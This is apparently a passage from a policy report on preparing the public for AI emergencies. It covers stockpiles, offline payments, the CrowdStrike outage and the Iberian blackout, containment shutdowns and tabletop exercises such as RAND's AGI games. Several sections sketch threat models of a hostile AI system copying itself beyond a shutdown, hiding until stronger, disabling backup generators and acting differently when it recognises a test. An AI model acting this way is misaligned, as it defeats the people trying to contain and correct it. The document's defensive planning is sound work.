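### Whether prepared homes free responders for others

Ministers also argue that a household with supplies helps its neighbours. In 2024 Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, said in support of the "Prepare" website that each prepared person would let the government focus on people who were not prepared (Ward, 2024, *Oliver Dowden to tell Brits to stockpile three days worth*). The security minister, Dan Jarvis, made a similar argument for "Be Ready".

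The claim is plausible, but Pickering and colleagues found no good evidence on how far kits reduce demand for essential services, and the Florida study did not find that they reduced visits for medical care. The effect probably depends on the service. When a water company hands out bottles, families with water at home don't need to join the queue. Kits are less likely to reduce demand for ambulances, because the people most likely to need one are old, ill or disabled, and stored food doesn't prevent emergencies such as heart attacks. A healthy, well-off couple who would never have called for help also don't reduce demand by buying supplies.

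The argument therefore best supports preparing the people who rely on services most. The Priority Services Register does some of this, although a utility that has lost its own computers may be unable to use its list. Coussins wants public bodies to share data more easily to find vulnerable people, and wants national and local volunteer registers. Volunteers could visit when phones are down, which would help a frail neighbour more than another household's spare tinned food would.

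## Public stockpiles and fallback services

Households can store water and tinned food, but only a government or a large organisation can keep a warehouse of masks or a spare grid transformer. Large organisations can also maintain fallback services, which are slower ways of doing a job when the usual system fails. Examples are offline card payments, hand-operated pumps, and paper forms in hospitals.

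| Reserve | Who can hold it | AI emergency it suits best | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, medicines and vaccines | Health ministries, hospitals, drug companies | Disease outbreak | Vaccines and many medicines work only against diseases that planners expected |
| Food and fuel | Governments, wholesalers, oil companies | Long cyberattack, or a shutdown ordered to contain an AI system | Someone has to deliver them while ordering and payment systems are down |
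| Spare grid parts | Electricity companies | Cyberattack that physically damages equipment | No help if only the software has failed |
| Offline payments | Banks and shops | Loss of data networks, whether accidental or deliberate | Shop terminals still need power |
| Manual controls | Utilities, pipelines, factories | Cyberattack, or AI agents loose in control software | Needs enough staff who know how to use them |
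| Paper procedures | Hospitals, pharmacies, emergency services | Any loss of computers | Slow, and staff forget them without practice |

Public stockpiles and fallback services do little to help when people can no longer tell which information to trust, although a doctor with a paper copy of a patient's prescriptions can check a suspicious electronic record against it.

Spare parts and manual controls help a power grid recover from different kinds of attack. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in 2024 American buyers often waited two years or more for one, so a grid that lost several and had no spares could be short of power for a long time. But most cyberattacks do not destroy equipment. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Staff restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations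 and closing the breakers by hand, which they could not have done if the manual switches had been removed to save money.

Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) suggests that a key lapse in Colonial Pipeline's preparedness in 2021 was its failure to plan for shutting down and restarting by hand. It recommends the American military's practice of keeping three backups for essential systems, each used if the one before it fails.

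### Sizing and replacing a stockpile

A stockpile has to last until new supplies arrive. Suppose a health service would use five million masks a day in an outbreak, and manufacturers would need 90 days to expand production. It should store 450 million masks. If masks last five years, it has to replace 90 million of them each year. Its hospitals use 30 million in a normal year, so it can rotate the stock by sending them the oldest masks and buying new ones for the warehouse. The other 60 million will expire unused. At 5p each, they would cost £3 million a year. That is very little compared with the cost of an outbreak, but it looks like waste in years without one.

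The American and British reserves both failed in 2020. The US Strategic National Stockpile had supplied about 85 million N95 respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter fine particles, during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the government largely failed to replace them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million unexpired respirators. Health officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion in a year of severe pandemic, a rate at which the reserve would have lasted about 30 hours.

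The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, later found that from 2015 to 2021 the stockpile held most of the recommended types of medical supplies, but often in smaller quantities than recommended. Officials blamed their budget, much of which had gone to supplies for anthrax and smallpox. Those supplies could save many lives if AI helped someone release either disease. Masks are a better choice against an unknown threat because they partly protect against almost anything that spreads through the air.

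Distribution caused more trouble. Early shipments were divided among the states by their populations in the 2010 census, so places with few cases received masks that New York needed more. Montgomery County, Alabama, received nearly 6,000 masks that had expired in 2010, some of them with dry rot.

Britain's reserves, planned for influenza, held about two weeks' supply of most of the protective equipment that staff needed during COVID-19. They held no gowns, although government advisers had recommended in June 2019 that they be bought. According to the National Audit Office, the government then spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items between February and July 2020, about £10 billion more than they would have cost at 2019 prices. The auditors also found that central supplies met about 80% of the estimated needs of NHS trusts from March to July, but only 10% of those of social care. Care homes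 were outside the usual supply chain, so larger reserves would have helped them little without a way to deliver the goods.

Buying in a hurry was wasteful too. In its 2020–21 accounts, the health department wrote £8.7 billion off the value of protective equipment because prices had fallen and some items were defective, unsuitable or likely to expire. A larger reserve bought in quiet years would have avoided much of this loss.

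### Finland's emergency supply system

Finland never dismantled its Cold War reserves. Its National Emergency Supply Agency draws on a fund financed mostly by a small levy on energy. For many years the rate on electricity was 0.013 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a home using 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year paid about 65 cents. In 2018 the government set targets of at least six months' grain and five months' imported fuel. Drug companies must hold between three and ten months' supply of many medicines, which they can rotate through their normal sales.

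In March 2020 Finland's stockpiling agency released masks to hospitals while other countries were still looking for sellers. But it handled the purchase of additional masks badly. Two million surgical masks that arrived from China in April proved unsuitable for hospitals, and the agency's head resigned after the agency paid millions of euros to Finnish middlemen. The reserve gave Finland time, but officials were still poor at buying masks under pressure. Finland also keeps many details of its stores secret, so outsiders can check its stockpiling targets more easily than its actual stocks.

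In an AI emergency, the most useful part of the Finnish system may be its committees. Companies in energy, food, finance and other industries regularly meet officials to plan for disruptions, so officials already know which wholesalers can deliver without their ordering software.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the affected software was running again six days later.

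Fallback services worked unevenly. Many British family doctors lost access to their records and appointment systems and used paper instead, while the 999 emergency line kept running. In the United States, some 911 call centres failed. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the hospital services that failed, 58% were back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

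Most US airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its software for matching crews to flights could not catch up with the backlog. Its staff could restart the computers but had no practical way to reassign thousands of displaced crew members by hand.

During the CrowdStrike outage, a backup computer was useless if it had received the same faulty update. An AI system that gained control of a widely used update service could cause similar damage and then resist repairs. Recovery could then be harder than it was for CrowdStrike's customers, who knew which file to delete and did not have to stop it from reinstalling itself.

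### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, blamed a combination of factors, including poor voltage control and power stations disconnecting one after another. Neither AI nor an attack caused the blackout.

Restoring the transmission grid after the failure took just under 12 hours in Portugal and about 15 and a half in Spain. Portugal had two power plants that could start without outside electricity, but their first attempts failed, and they succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, according to ENTSO-E (2025). A restored line from Spain then sped up the work. If a government cut power across a whole continent to contain an AI system, no neighbouring grid would be running to help with the restart.

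*When the lights went out* shows that 45 minutes into the blackout, the Portuguese authorities saw the need for a special national command structure. They planned to create it only once they knew whether the event was a civil emergency or a security incident.

Services with their own power did much better than those without:

- **Hospitals.** Many kept their records and diagnostic equipment working on generators, as Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout in Spain*, found. But no Spanish ambulance service had a plan for a blackout, and most petrol stations could not pump fuel. Some ambulance services had older radios as a backup, but staff often didn't know how to use them.
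- **Phones.** In some areas, calls to the 112 emergency number did not connect. In Portugal, one mobile operator with strong backup power held up far better than another with little, according to Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*.
- **Flights.** ENAIRE, which runs Spain's air traffic control, says its backup systems kept flights moving throughout, though with restrictions.

Whether customers could pay depended mostly on the shop. *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) estimates that card payments fell by about 55%. At the worst moments, small shops took over 80% fewer than normal, partly because many had closed. Large shops more often had generators, and some could accept a chip and PIN without a connection, so they lost less business and sometimes served customers whom smaller shops had turned away. This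 supports Jackson's argument that resilience can be a commercial advantage as well as a cost.

The national system for settling payments between banks ran normally all day, but this was little help to customers with no signal. In many areas, connections returned only two hours after the power did. Fewer than 4% of cash machines had an alternative power source. Banco de España's *How do we pay when the power goes out?* adds that the machines that still worked ran out of banknotes, while others shut down with cash inside.

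In June 2026 the Spanish government announced that it would require mobile operators to have enough batteries to keep 75% of the population covered for four hours, with the requirement phased in. *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) said the government would approve the decree by the end of the year. The target is modest, though it would at least give officials time to send an alert. On the day of the blackout, four hours of battery power would have kept phones connected only until about 4:30 p.m., when most of the grid was still down.

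### Card payments without a network

Sweden has prepared more than most countries for a payment failure, because so few of its people use cash. Since 1 July 2026, most adults with a card from one of seven banks have been able to buy food, medicines and fuel during a data outage of up to seven days. Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains that the customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, the chip approves the purchase up to a set limit, and the terminal stores the payment. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the payment on and the banks settle it.

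*Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (Riksbank, 2025) describes an agreement under which the bank that issued the card takes the risk that the customer has no money, for offline purchases up to a limit of at least 2,000 kronor (about €200). Each new card should also have a total offline allowance large enough for a household's essentials for a week. The allowance resets the next time the card goes online, and banks should update or replace older cards with lower limits. The parties promised to "strive" for these terms, so a serious outage would be the first full test of whether every bank and shop had met them.

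The scheme has gaps. Contactless cards and phones don't work offline, so anyone who has forgotten their PIN cannot pay offline. The scheme also excludes people under 18 and unstaffed petrol stations, according to Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). Swish, the phone payment service that most Swedes use, still needs a connection, although Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) treats an offline version as a priority. The agreement covers failures of data communication, so it may not help if the fault is inside a bank. In April 2026 a supplier's technical failure left many Swedbank customers unable to reach their money, according to Dagens PS's *Sverige extremt sårbart när kontanterna försvinner* (2026).

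Cash covers some of these gaps. A Swedish law that also took effect on 1 July requires food shops and pharmacies to accept cash at staffed tills. But Dagens PS cites a survey in which most households had less than 1,000 kronor at home, while a family of four needs about 2,500 kronor for a week's food.

Offline card payments would let people in Sweden keep buying food if the government cut data networks for several days to contain a runaway AI system but left the power on. Buying food would be much harder if the system had already corrupted the shops' terminals.

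### Whether reserves make a shutdown more likely

Gruetzemacher argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that such preparations could help stop an AI system, as well as comfort people while others stop it. Because a containment shutdown does great harm, he thinks leaders should order one only when the incident would do at least comparable damage. More resilient supplies of food, medicine and power reduce the harm from a shutdown, so leaders can justify one earlier and are more likely to order it.

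Fallback services could let leaders order a protective shutdown on weaker evidence, under the cost-loss rule used for public warnings. Spain's main employers' federation put the cost of the blackout at about €1.6 billion. Suppose a deliberate shutdown would cost the same and would certainly prevent an AI-caused loss of €40 billion, a figure invented for illustration. Under that rule, leaders should order the shutdown if they think the loss is more than 4% likely. If generators and offline payments halved the cost of the shutdown, the threshold would fall to 2%. If this cheaper shutdown had only an even chance of working, the threshold would return to 4%.

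Leaders may not follow this arithmetic, and Gruetzemacher does not test whether they would. The closest evidence comes from electricity companies deciding whether to cut power to prevent wildfires. Hawaiian Electric left its lines on before the Lahaina fire of August 2023, and investigators later traced the fire to a broken line that the company had re-energised. Its chief executive said afterwards that cutting the power could have endangered people who relied on medical devices and stopped pumps that supplied water to firefighters. She was defending the company against lawsuits, so her account may be biased. But if the patients and the pumps had had backup power, those reasons would have been much weaker.

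Other operators have ordered shutdowns without much preparation. In October 2019 the California utility PG&E cut off more than 700,000 customers, many of whom were not ready. It was already bankrupt because of earlier fires, so it had good reason to fear another fire more than angry customers. Colonial shut its pipeline about an hour after finding a ransom note. Resilience probably makes a shutdown easier to order, but the decision also depends on who will be blamed for acting or for waiting.

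Fallback services that make a shutdown easier to bear also make it easier to order one by mistake or for bad reasons. Egypt's government cut off the internet for about five days during the protests of January 2011, and better fallback services would have made the shutdown less harmful to the government itself. This risk is another reason to put time limits on emergency powers.

### The harm of the shutdown itself

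Cutting power can kill people even when it works as intended. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths with the number expected without the blackout. It estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. The official count was seven. Women over 84 were the worst affected group. An earlier analysis, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 extra deaths, but its range included zero.

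Konstantinoudis and Riou detected no increase in deaths in Portugal, and none in Spain over the whole week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway, or the effect may be hard to see among a week's ordinary deaths. The blackout was short and the weather was mild. The researchers cite a typhoon-related blackout in Tokyo in 2019, after which deaths rose by about 11% over three days. A week without power in January could be far worse, because generators would run out of fuel and homes would get cold.

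A containment shutdown could easily last that long. Engineers in Spain could restore power as soon as the grid was stable, but officials containing a hostile AI system would first have to rule out the dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns of. Nobody could promise an end date, so the shutdown might outlast Sweden's offline payments, which are designed for only seven days. Gruetzemacher accepts that a widespread power shutdown could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care.

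His argument is therefore much stronger for data networks than for power. If the power stays on, water pumps, fridges and ventilators keep working and shops can take offline payments, so governments could make several days without data networks bearable at a fairly modest cost. No reserve that any country now holds would do the same for a long national blackout, although backup power for hospitals, water pumps and people on ventilators would reduce deaths.

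### Whether this would deter a hostile system

Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience could deter an adversarial AI system from trying to take control, because the system would expect people to be more willing to shut it down and would be less sure of succeeding.

To be deterred, a system would need to know about the preparations, believe that leaders would use them, and prefer staying under control to gambling. A system with goals like that might well be deterred, but it could also respond by hiding until it was stronger, copying itself to devices that a shutdown would miss, or disabling the backup generators first. Gruetzemacher himself notes that a system expecting to be replaced soon might take large risks, since it would have little to lose by failing. Deterrence would also not prevent accidents, because in those no system is weighing its chances.

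Waiting would still be better than an immediate attack if people used the time to find the problem. Researchers could get some evidence about deterrence by placing AI agents in simulated companies, varying how easily the staff could shut them down, and counting how often the agents tried to escape. The results would be hard to interpret, because an agent that recognised the test might behave differently outside it. Until there is better evidence, governments should choose reserves based on how well they would help people survive outages, and treat any deterrence as a bonus.

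## Exercises and drills

Exercises let officials find problems while they are still easy to fix. For example, Spanish ambulance staff did not know how to use their backup radios during the 2025 blackout, and an afternoon's practice could have taught them. Officials are usually good at finding such problems but much worse at fixing them.

### From tabletop to public drill

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) divides exercises into those in which people talk and those in which they act. A tabletop exercise involves only talk, so it can cover a week of a crisis in a morning. It is cheap, and it suits a new plan because each agency learns what the others expect of it. Its main weakness is that participants only imagine making phone calls, so it doesn't test whether real calls would get through.

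A drill rehearses one task, such as evacuating a building. In a functional exercise, managers work in real time from their usual command centres, but the crews and casualties are simulated. A full-scale exercise tests the whole plan, with staff at every level doing their jobs under pressure, and often reveals errors that nobody noticed in discussion. English hospitals must hold a tabletop exercise every year and a major live one every three years.

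Members of the public seldom take part in these exercises, except as pretend casualties. Their own drills take place in schools, offices and sometimes whole cities.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose that Arden, the invented county whose power and card payments failed on a Friday afternoon, had held a tabletop exercise a year earlier. The organisers start with a measurable objective: the county should agree on an alert within 30 minutes of learning about the failure, and tell people where to check it. "Improve coordination" would be a poor objective because it doesn't define what would count as failure.

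The organizers invite the emergency manager, the fire chief, an engineer from the electricity company, a hospital manager, a supermarket manager and someone from the local radio station. A facilitator describes the outage, then adds news at intervals. Twenty minutes in, a forged county alert tells residents to withdraw their cash. Later a reporter asks whether AI is responsible, and then the mobile masts run out of battery. Two observers write down what the players decide and when.

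The players agree on the wording of the alert in 22 minutes. Then the facilitator asks who would send it, and the only two people with a login are on holiday that week. The fire chief adds that two of the county's five stations have no generator, although the draft alert tells people with medical equipment to go to "a fire station".

The debrief takes place straight afterwards, before people forget or start defending themselves. The organisers then write a report that gives each problem an owner, a deadline and a test:

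| Problem | Correction | Owner and deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody available could send the alert | Train three more people, on different shifts | Emergency manager, 30 days | An unannounced night drill on a closed test system |
| Two fire stations have no backup power | Name the other three in the alert | Fire chief, one week | Run each station's generator for four hours |
| The radio station could not tell a real alert from a forgery | Give presenters a number to call and a code phrase | Station manager, two weeks | Send the station a fake alert, marked as an exercise |

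The county benefits only after someone makes these corrections. If the night drill then fails, the emergency manager has to change the plan again.

### AI exercises so far

The US government held its first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA brought together more than 50 experts for four hours, including staff from the FBI, the National Security Agency, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. They worked through a simulated attack on a system that used AI and practised sharing information. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), CISA did not disclose what the incident was. One of its organisers said the exercise helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's offices, which is harder to do during an emergency.

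In January 2025, after a second exercise, CISA published the playbook that came out of this work. It is a voluntary guide for companies and agencies on sharing information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. It would not help an official decide what to tell the public.

The same month, the Center for AI Policy held a tabletop exercise on AI threats to emergency response with Fairfax County, Virginia, at the county's emergency operations center. The advocacy group had called the previous October for government exercises on AI catastrophes. Its *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* describes how players first heard presentations on how quickly AI was improving, then discussed threats that experts expected within six to twelve months.

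Their practical conclusions were sensible. If a cloned voice orders a fire crew across town, for example, the crew should call back on a known number before leaving. Emergency call centres also need rules for handling floods of fake calls. Before the event, 87% of the emergency responders surveyed were at most slightly concerned about AI disrupting their work. Center for AI Policy staff reported that the overwhelming majority were significantly more concerned by the end. But the organisers wanted to raise concern and had just spent part of the day doing so, and greater concern does not necessarily make responders better prepared.

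RAND has run by far the largest published series. Its "Day After AGI" games concern artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. RAND had earlier used the same method for nuclear proliferation and then adapted it to information warfare, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. Girven, who helps run the games, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

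Each game lasts two hours and needs no preparation. In the standard version, players act as the president's senior security advisers. They respond to a crisis, learn that it has changed, usually for the worse, and respond again. The published reports include *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*.

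| Scenario | Games | What happens | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles; rogue AI agents turn out to be responsible | Faster attribution, backup infrastructure, a plan written beforehand |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic | Above all, better disease surveillance and early warning |
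| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure | Clear leadership, better links between federal and state officials |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China announces a $200 billion push for AGI; an American company says it has already succeeded | A credible way to check the company's claim |
| Five others, including Cyber Surprise and European Energy | 26 | Advances in AI outpace governance | Playbooks for a time when public legitimacy, the economy and technical control might all fail |

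The 26 games in the last row took place between June 2025 and February 2026, and RAND combined their results in one report. That makes it easier to see which needs recur across different crises, but the findings are players' opinions, and nobody has tested whether what they asked for would have helped.

Across the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. One run had a single official among 12 players. The players' discussions in these games are a good source of questions for planners, but because most players were not officials, they are a weaker guide to what a real president's advisers would do.

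A different series of games, Intelligence Rising, covers the years before a catastrophe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years and found that races between developers were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding disaster. These findings apply more to prevention than to emergency response.

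### What the players said about informing the public

In two of the four Robot Insurgency games, players chose to discuss how the public would respond. At first they mainly wanted to avoid panic, a concern that decades of disaster research suggest was misplaced. Once they knew that rogue AI agents were loose, they became more broadly interested in how people might protect themselves.

Smith and colleagues report that both groups wanted public messages planned in advance but could not agree on what the messages should ask people to do. Some players thought the danger might justify a kind of civil defence in which people destroyed robots and other machines that could be turned against them. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and might make the damage worse.

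The second argument is much stronger. Someone in the street cannot tell a compromised delivery robot from one that is working normally, and a control box they smash might belong to a water pump. Telling people to switch off and unplug their own robots, drones or cars would achieve part of the same result with far less risk. The disagreement also shows that a communications plan would be of little use unless officials had first decided what protective action people should take.

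Players in the Societal Warfare games concluded that hostile stories spread because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because the stories were convincing. They also thought that state and local officials might face a campaign before the federal government did, without a clear way to reach federal agencies and with little understanding of the systems involved. The point about local officials is plausible, since residents call the county first. The claim about distrust needs better evidence, because no member of the public read the stories, and former officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers imagined how the public would react.

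No published account of these exercises mentions ordinary residents among the players, though the law students probably came closest. A supermarket cashier or a home carer would notice different problems, such as how a patient's relatives would get into the house if the door had a smart lock.

RAND could fill part of this gap at little cost. The facilitator could give players ten minutes to write the alert themselves in no more than 360 characters. Researchers could then show the alerts to a few hundred people and ask what they would do. Officials would then have specific text to improve, instead of a general wish for "effective messaging".

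### Whether exercises work

Skryabina and colleagues describe a common way to judge training on four levels: whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether results improved. Most research on exercises covers only the first two levels.

A 2017 review by Skryabina et al., *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, covered 86 studies, 65 of them from the United States. Participants generally felt better prepared and understood their roles better, while organisations found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies examined the effects on daily work or on the response to a real emergency.

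Later reviews have found much the same. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 studies on how to design better exercises for public health agencies. Ten described a single exercise, and only six reported enough detail to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covered 29 papers and also called for more rigorous evaluation. According to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, the United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but has little systematic data on which measures work.

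Participants' opinions can be misleading. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after pandemic exercises in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that they were better prepared. But people who have just spent a day on an exercise are inclined to think it was worthwhile. According to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, participants rated an earlier set of exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, which is one of the best reasons to hold an exercise. However, countries in the same programme reported that exercises had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic.

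Four Swiss hospital pharmacies each held two full-scale exercises at least four months apart, one simulating a road accident and the other a terrorist attack. Observers found that the pharmacies completed an average of 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second, and that the time needed to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five (*Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*). After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans, which they had previously lacked. There was no comparison group, and staff may simply have got better at exercises, but the new written plans are a real improvement.

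The closest thing to a test in a real emergency came in Manchester. In March 2017, health services there held a tabletop exercise for 108 managers and a real-time exercise simulating an attack on the airport. Both used a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health workers who had responded to that year's attacks, and 79 of the 86 replies came from Manchester. Those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. In interviews, some described following the plan they had recently practised or helping colleagues who had missed the exercises. Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence", which is too generous because the responders volunteered for the study, rated their own preparedness,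 and may have differed in experience before either exercise. The study also did not compare patient outcomes.

One exercise held before the same attack did not help the response. In May 2016, a terrorism exercise in Manchester found that other emergency services could not get through to the police officer responsible for coordinating them. They had the same trouble on the night of the bombing, and fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena. The public inquiry criticised the services for not learning from the exercise.

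Exercises probably help when they are recent and people use them to correct a plan, though the evidence is too weak to say how much. They need not be elaborate. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that simple simulations gave hospital staff many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises, at much lower cost. For AI emergencies, where nobody knows which scenario to expect, ten cheap exercises on different scenarios would be a better use of money than one expensive exercise.

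### Lessons found and not acted on

Britain held Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people from the government, the health service and local agencies took part. The scenario began seven weeks into an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. They singled out social care capacity and said officials needed to better understand how the public would react.

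The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had completed only eight of Exercise Cygnus's 22 recommendations when the pandemic began more than three years later. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work. Cygnus still helped, because officials drafted emergency legislation after it that formed a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the government did not publish the report until October 2020, so outsiders could not press it to finish the rest.

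The inquiry's first report, in July 2024, also criticised the choice of scenario. Britain had prepared mainly for influenza, and had planned for coping with deaths but thought too little about stopping a disease from spreading. Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, had dealt with a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but officials did not build the capacity for either. Repeating one scenario can make an organisation better at the wrong task, and AI exercises carry the same risk if they all begin with a cyberattack.

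From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated travellers bringing a new influenza virus from China to Chicago, with 110 million Americans falling ill and 586,000 dying. The draft report, dated October 2019, described three problems that recurred within months in the COVID-19 pandemic: confusion about which federal agency was in charge, states that did not know how to request equipment, and an industry unable to make enough of it.

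Crimson Contagion is a weaker example of neglect than Cygnus because two months was too short to rebuild a supply chain. But it was not the first American pandemic exercise. The government had commissioned a model tabletop exercise from RAND in 2004, and its 2006 plan required states and communities to hold exercises, as *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* recounts. After 15 years of practice, the government should have settled basic questions about who was in charge.

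The British inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that the government publish the findings of every civil emergency exercise within three months and an action plan within six. Britain then held Exercise Pegasus on several days between September and November 2025, with ministers, the devolved governments and local agencies responding to an invented enterovirus. The government described it as the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Its size is a poor measure of its value, and a better one will be how many of its recommendations officials have completed after three years.

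AI exercises are especially likely to end with nobody responsible for acting on their lessons. A think tank can list the playbooks its players wanted but has no authority to set a federal agency a deadline for writing them. CISA's 2024 exercise did better because CISA both ran it and was responsible for the playbook.

### Drills with the public

Every October, millions of people take part in the Great ShakeOut, an earthquake drill that began in California in 2008. They drop to the floor, take cover under a table and hold on for about a minute. Lauren Vinnell and colleagues studied New Zealand's version in 2020 and found that participants knew more about what to do. But people who join voluntary drills tend to be more interested in earthquakes already, so the drill may explain only part of the difference.

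Before the tsunami of March 2011, schools in the Japanese city of Kamaishi had taught pupils to run for high ground without waiting for instructions and to keep climbing if they could. About 1,000 people in the city died or went missing, but nearly all of its roughly 3,000 primary and middle school pupils survived.

In one district of the same city, however, residents had held their evacuation drills at a low-lying community centre that was not an official tsunami shelter, partly because older people could reach it more easily. Many residents went there on the day of the tsunami, and more than 100 died. Drills can make unsafe actions habitual too, so organisers should not change the safe action to make a drill more convenient.

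School lockdown drills show that rehearsals can also do harm. About 95% of American public schools hold them to prepare for an armed intruder. Mai ElSherief and colleagues (2021) compared social media posts from communities around 114 schools in the 90 days before and after drills. Posts suggesting stress and anxiety rose by 42%, and those suggesting depression by 39%. These increases are large enough to take seriously, although posts are an imperfect measure of mental health and the study had support from Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control.

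Calmer drills seem to do less damage. In 2007, Elizabeth Zhe and Amanda Nickerson tested an intruder drill with 74 children and found that it increased their knowledge without making them more anxious. Jaclyn Schildkraut and colleagues later found that students in a New York school district felt better prepared after training and drills, but also less safe at school. In a much harsher drill at an Indiana primary school in 2019, officers lined up teachers and shot them with plastic pellets.

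### A day without phones or cards

A public drill for an AI emergency should let people practice their response rather than simulate the cause. For a cyberattack or a limited loss of control over an AI system, volunteers could go a day without using mobile phones or card payments. Services would keep running, and participants would keep their phones nearby for emergency calls.

A town could hold a drill on a Saturday. At noon the local radio station would broadcast an instruction, and households would have to find the right frequency without looking it up online. They would buy something with cash, walk to the official meeting point, and visit a neighbour who might need help. Shops would test offline payments and check how long their supply of change lasted.

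At the meeting point, volunteers could hand out printed messages, some genuine and some forged, for people to practise checking. Sending forged alerts to phones would be a bad idea, because screenshots would soon reach people who knew nothing about the drill. Every broadcast should begin and end with the word "exercise", and none should contain a phrase like the one that misled the officer in Hawaii.

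The main cost of an exercise is the value of people's time. If 2,000 residents spent three hours each, their time would be worth about $69,000 at the $11.50 an hour used in the tornado study. At that rate, a compulsory national exercise would take up billions of dollars' worth of time and be hard to justify. Most households could learn nearly as much in 15 minutes by finding the radio, counting the cash and writing down the address of the meeting point.

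A council could also test whether the drill works by holding it in 20 of 40 similar neighbourhoods, chosen at random. Six months later, it would announce a short radio test in all 40 and ask a sample of residents which word the presenter had read out at noon. If the neighbourhoods that held the drill did no better, the council could stop funding it. If a real outage came before the test, researchers could compare how many people in each group had gone without food, medicine or news.

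Preparing for an AI-aided outbreak needs a different kind of drill. Health departments in the United States have used seasonal flu clinics to practise vaccinating large numbers of people quickly. They can time the queue, see who doesn't turn up, and try again the following year. These drills also vaccinate several thousand people against flu, which is useful even if the outbreak never comes.

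## Talking about AI risk before any emergency

Most public communication about AI risk takes place when nothing has gone wrong. Officials have time to explain the danger and correct their mistakes, but people may forget what they heard, lose interest or decide that the officials were exaggerating. Unlike an alert, which has to get people to act within hours, a campaign has to persuade them to store water this month for an emergency that may never come.

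### Fear and efficacy

Many health campaigns try to frighten people into acting. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why this works only sometimes. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains that she combined several older theories, including one in which a frightened person tries to control either the danger or the fear.

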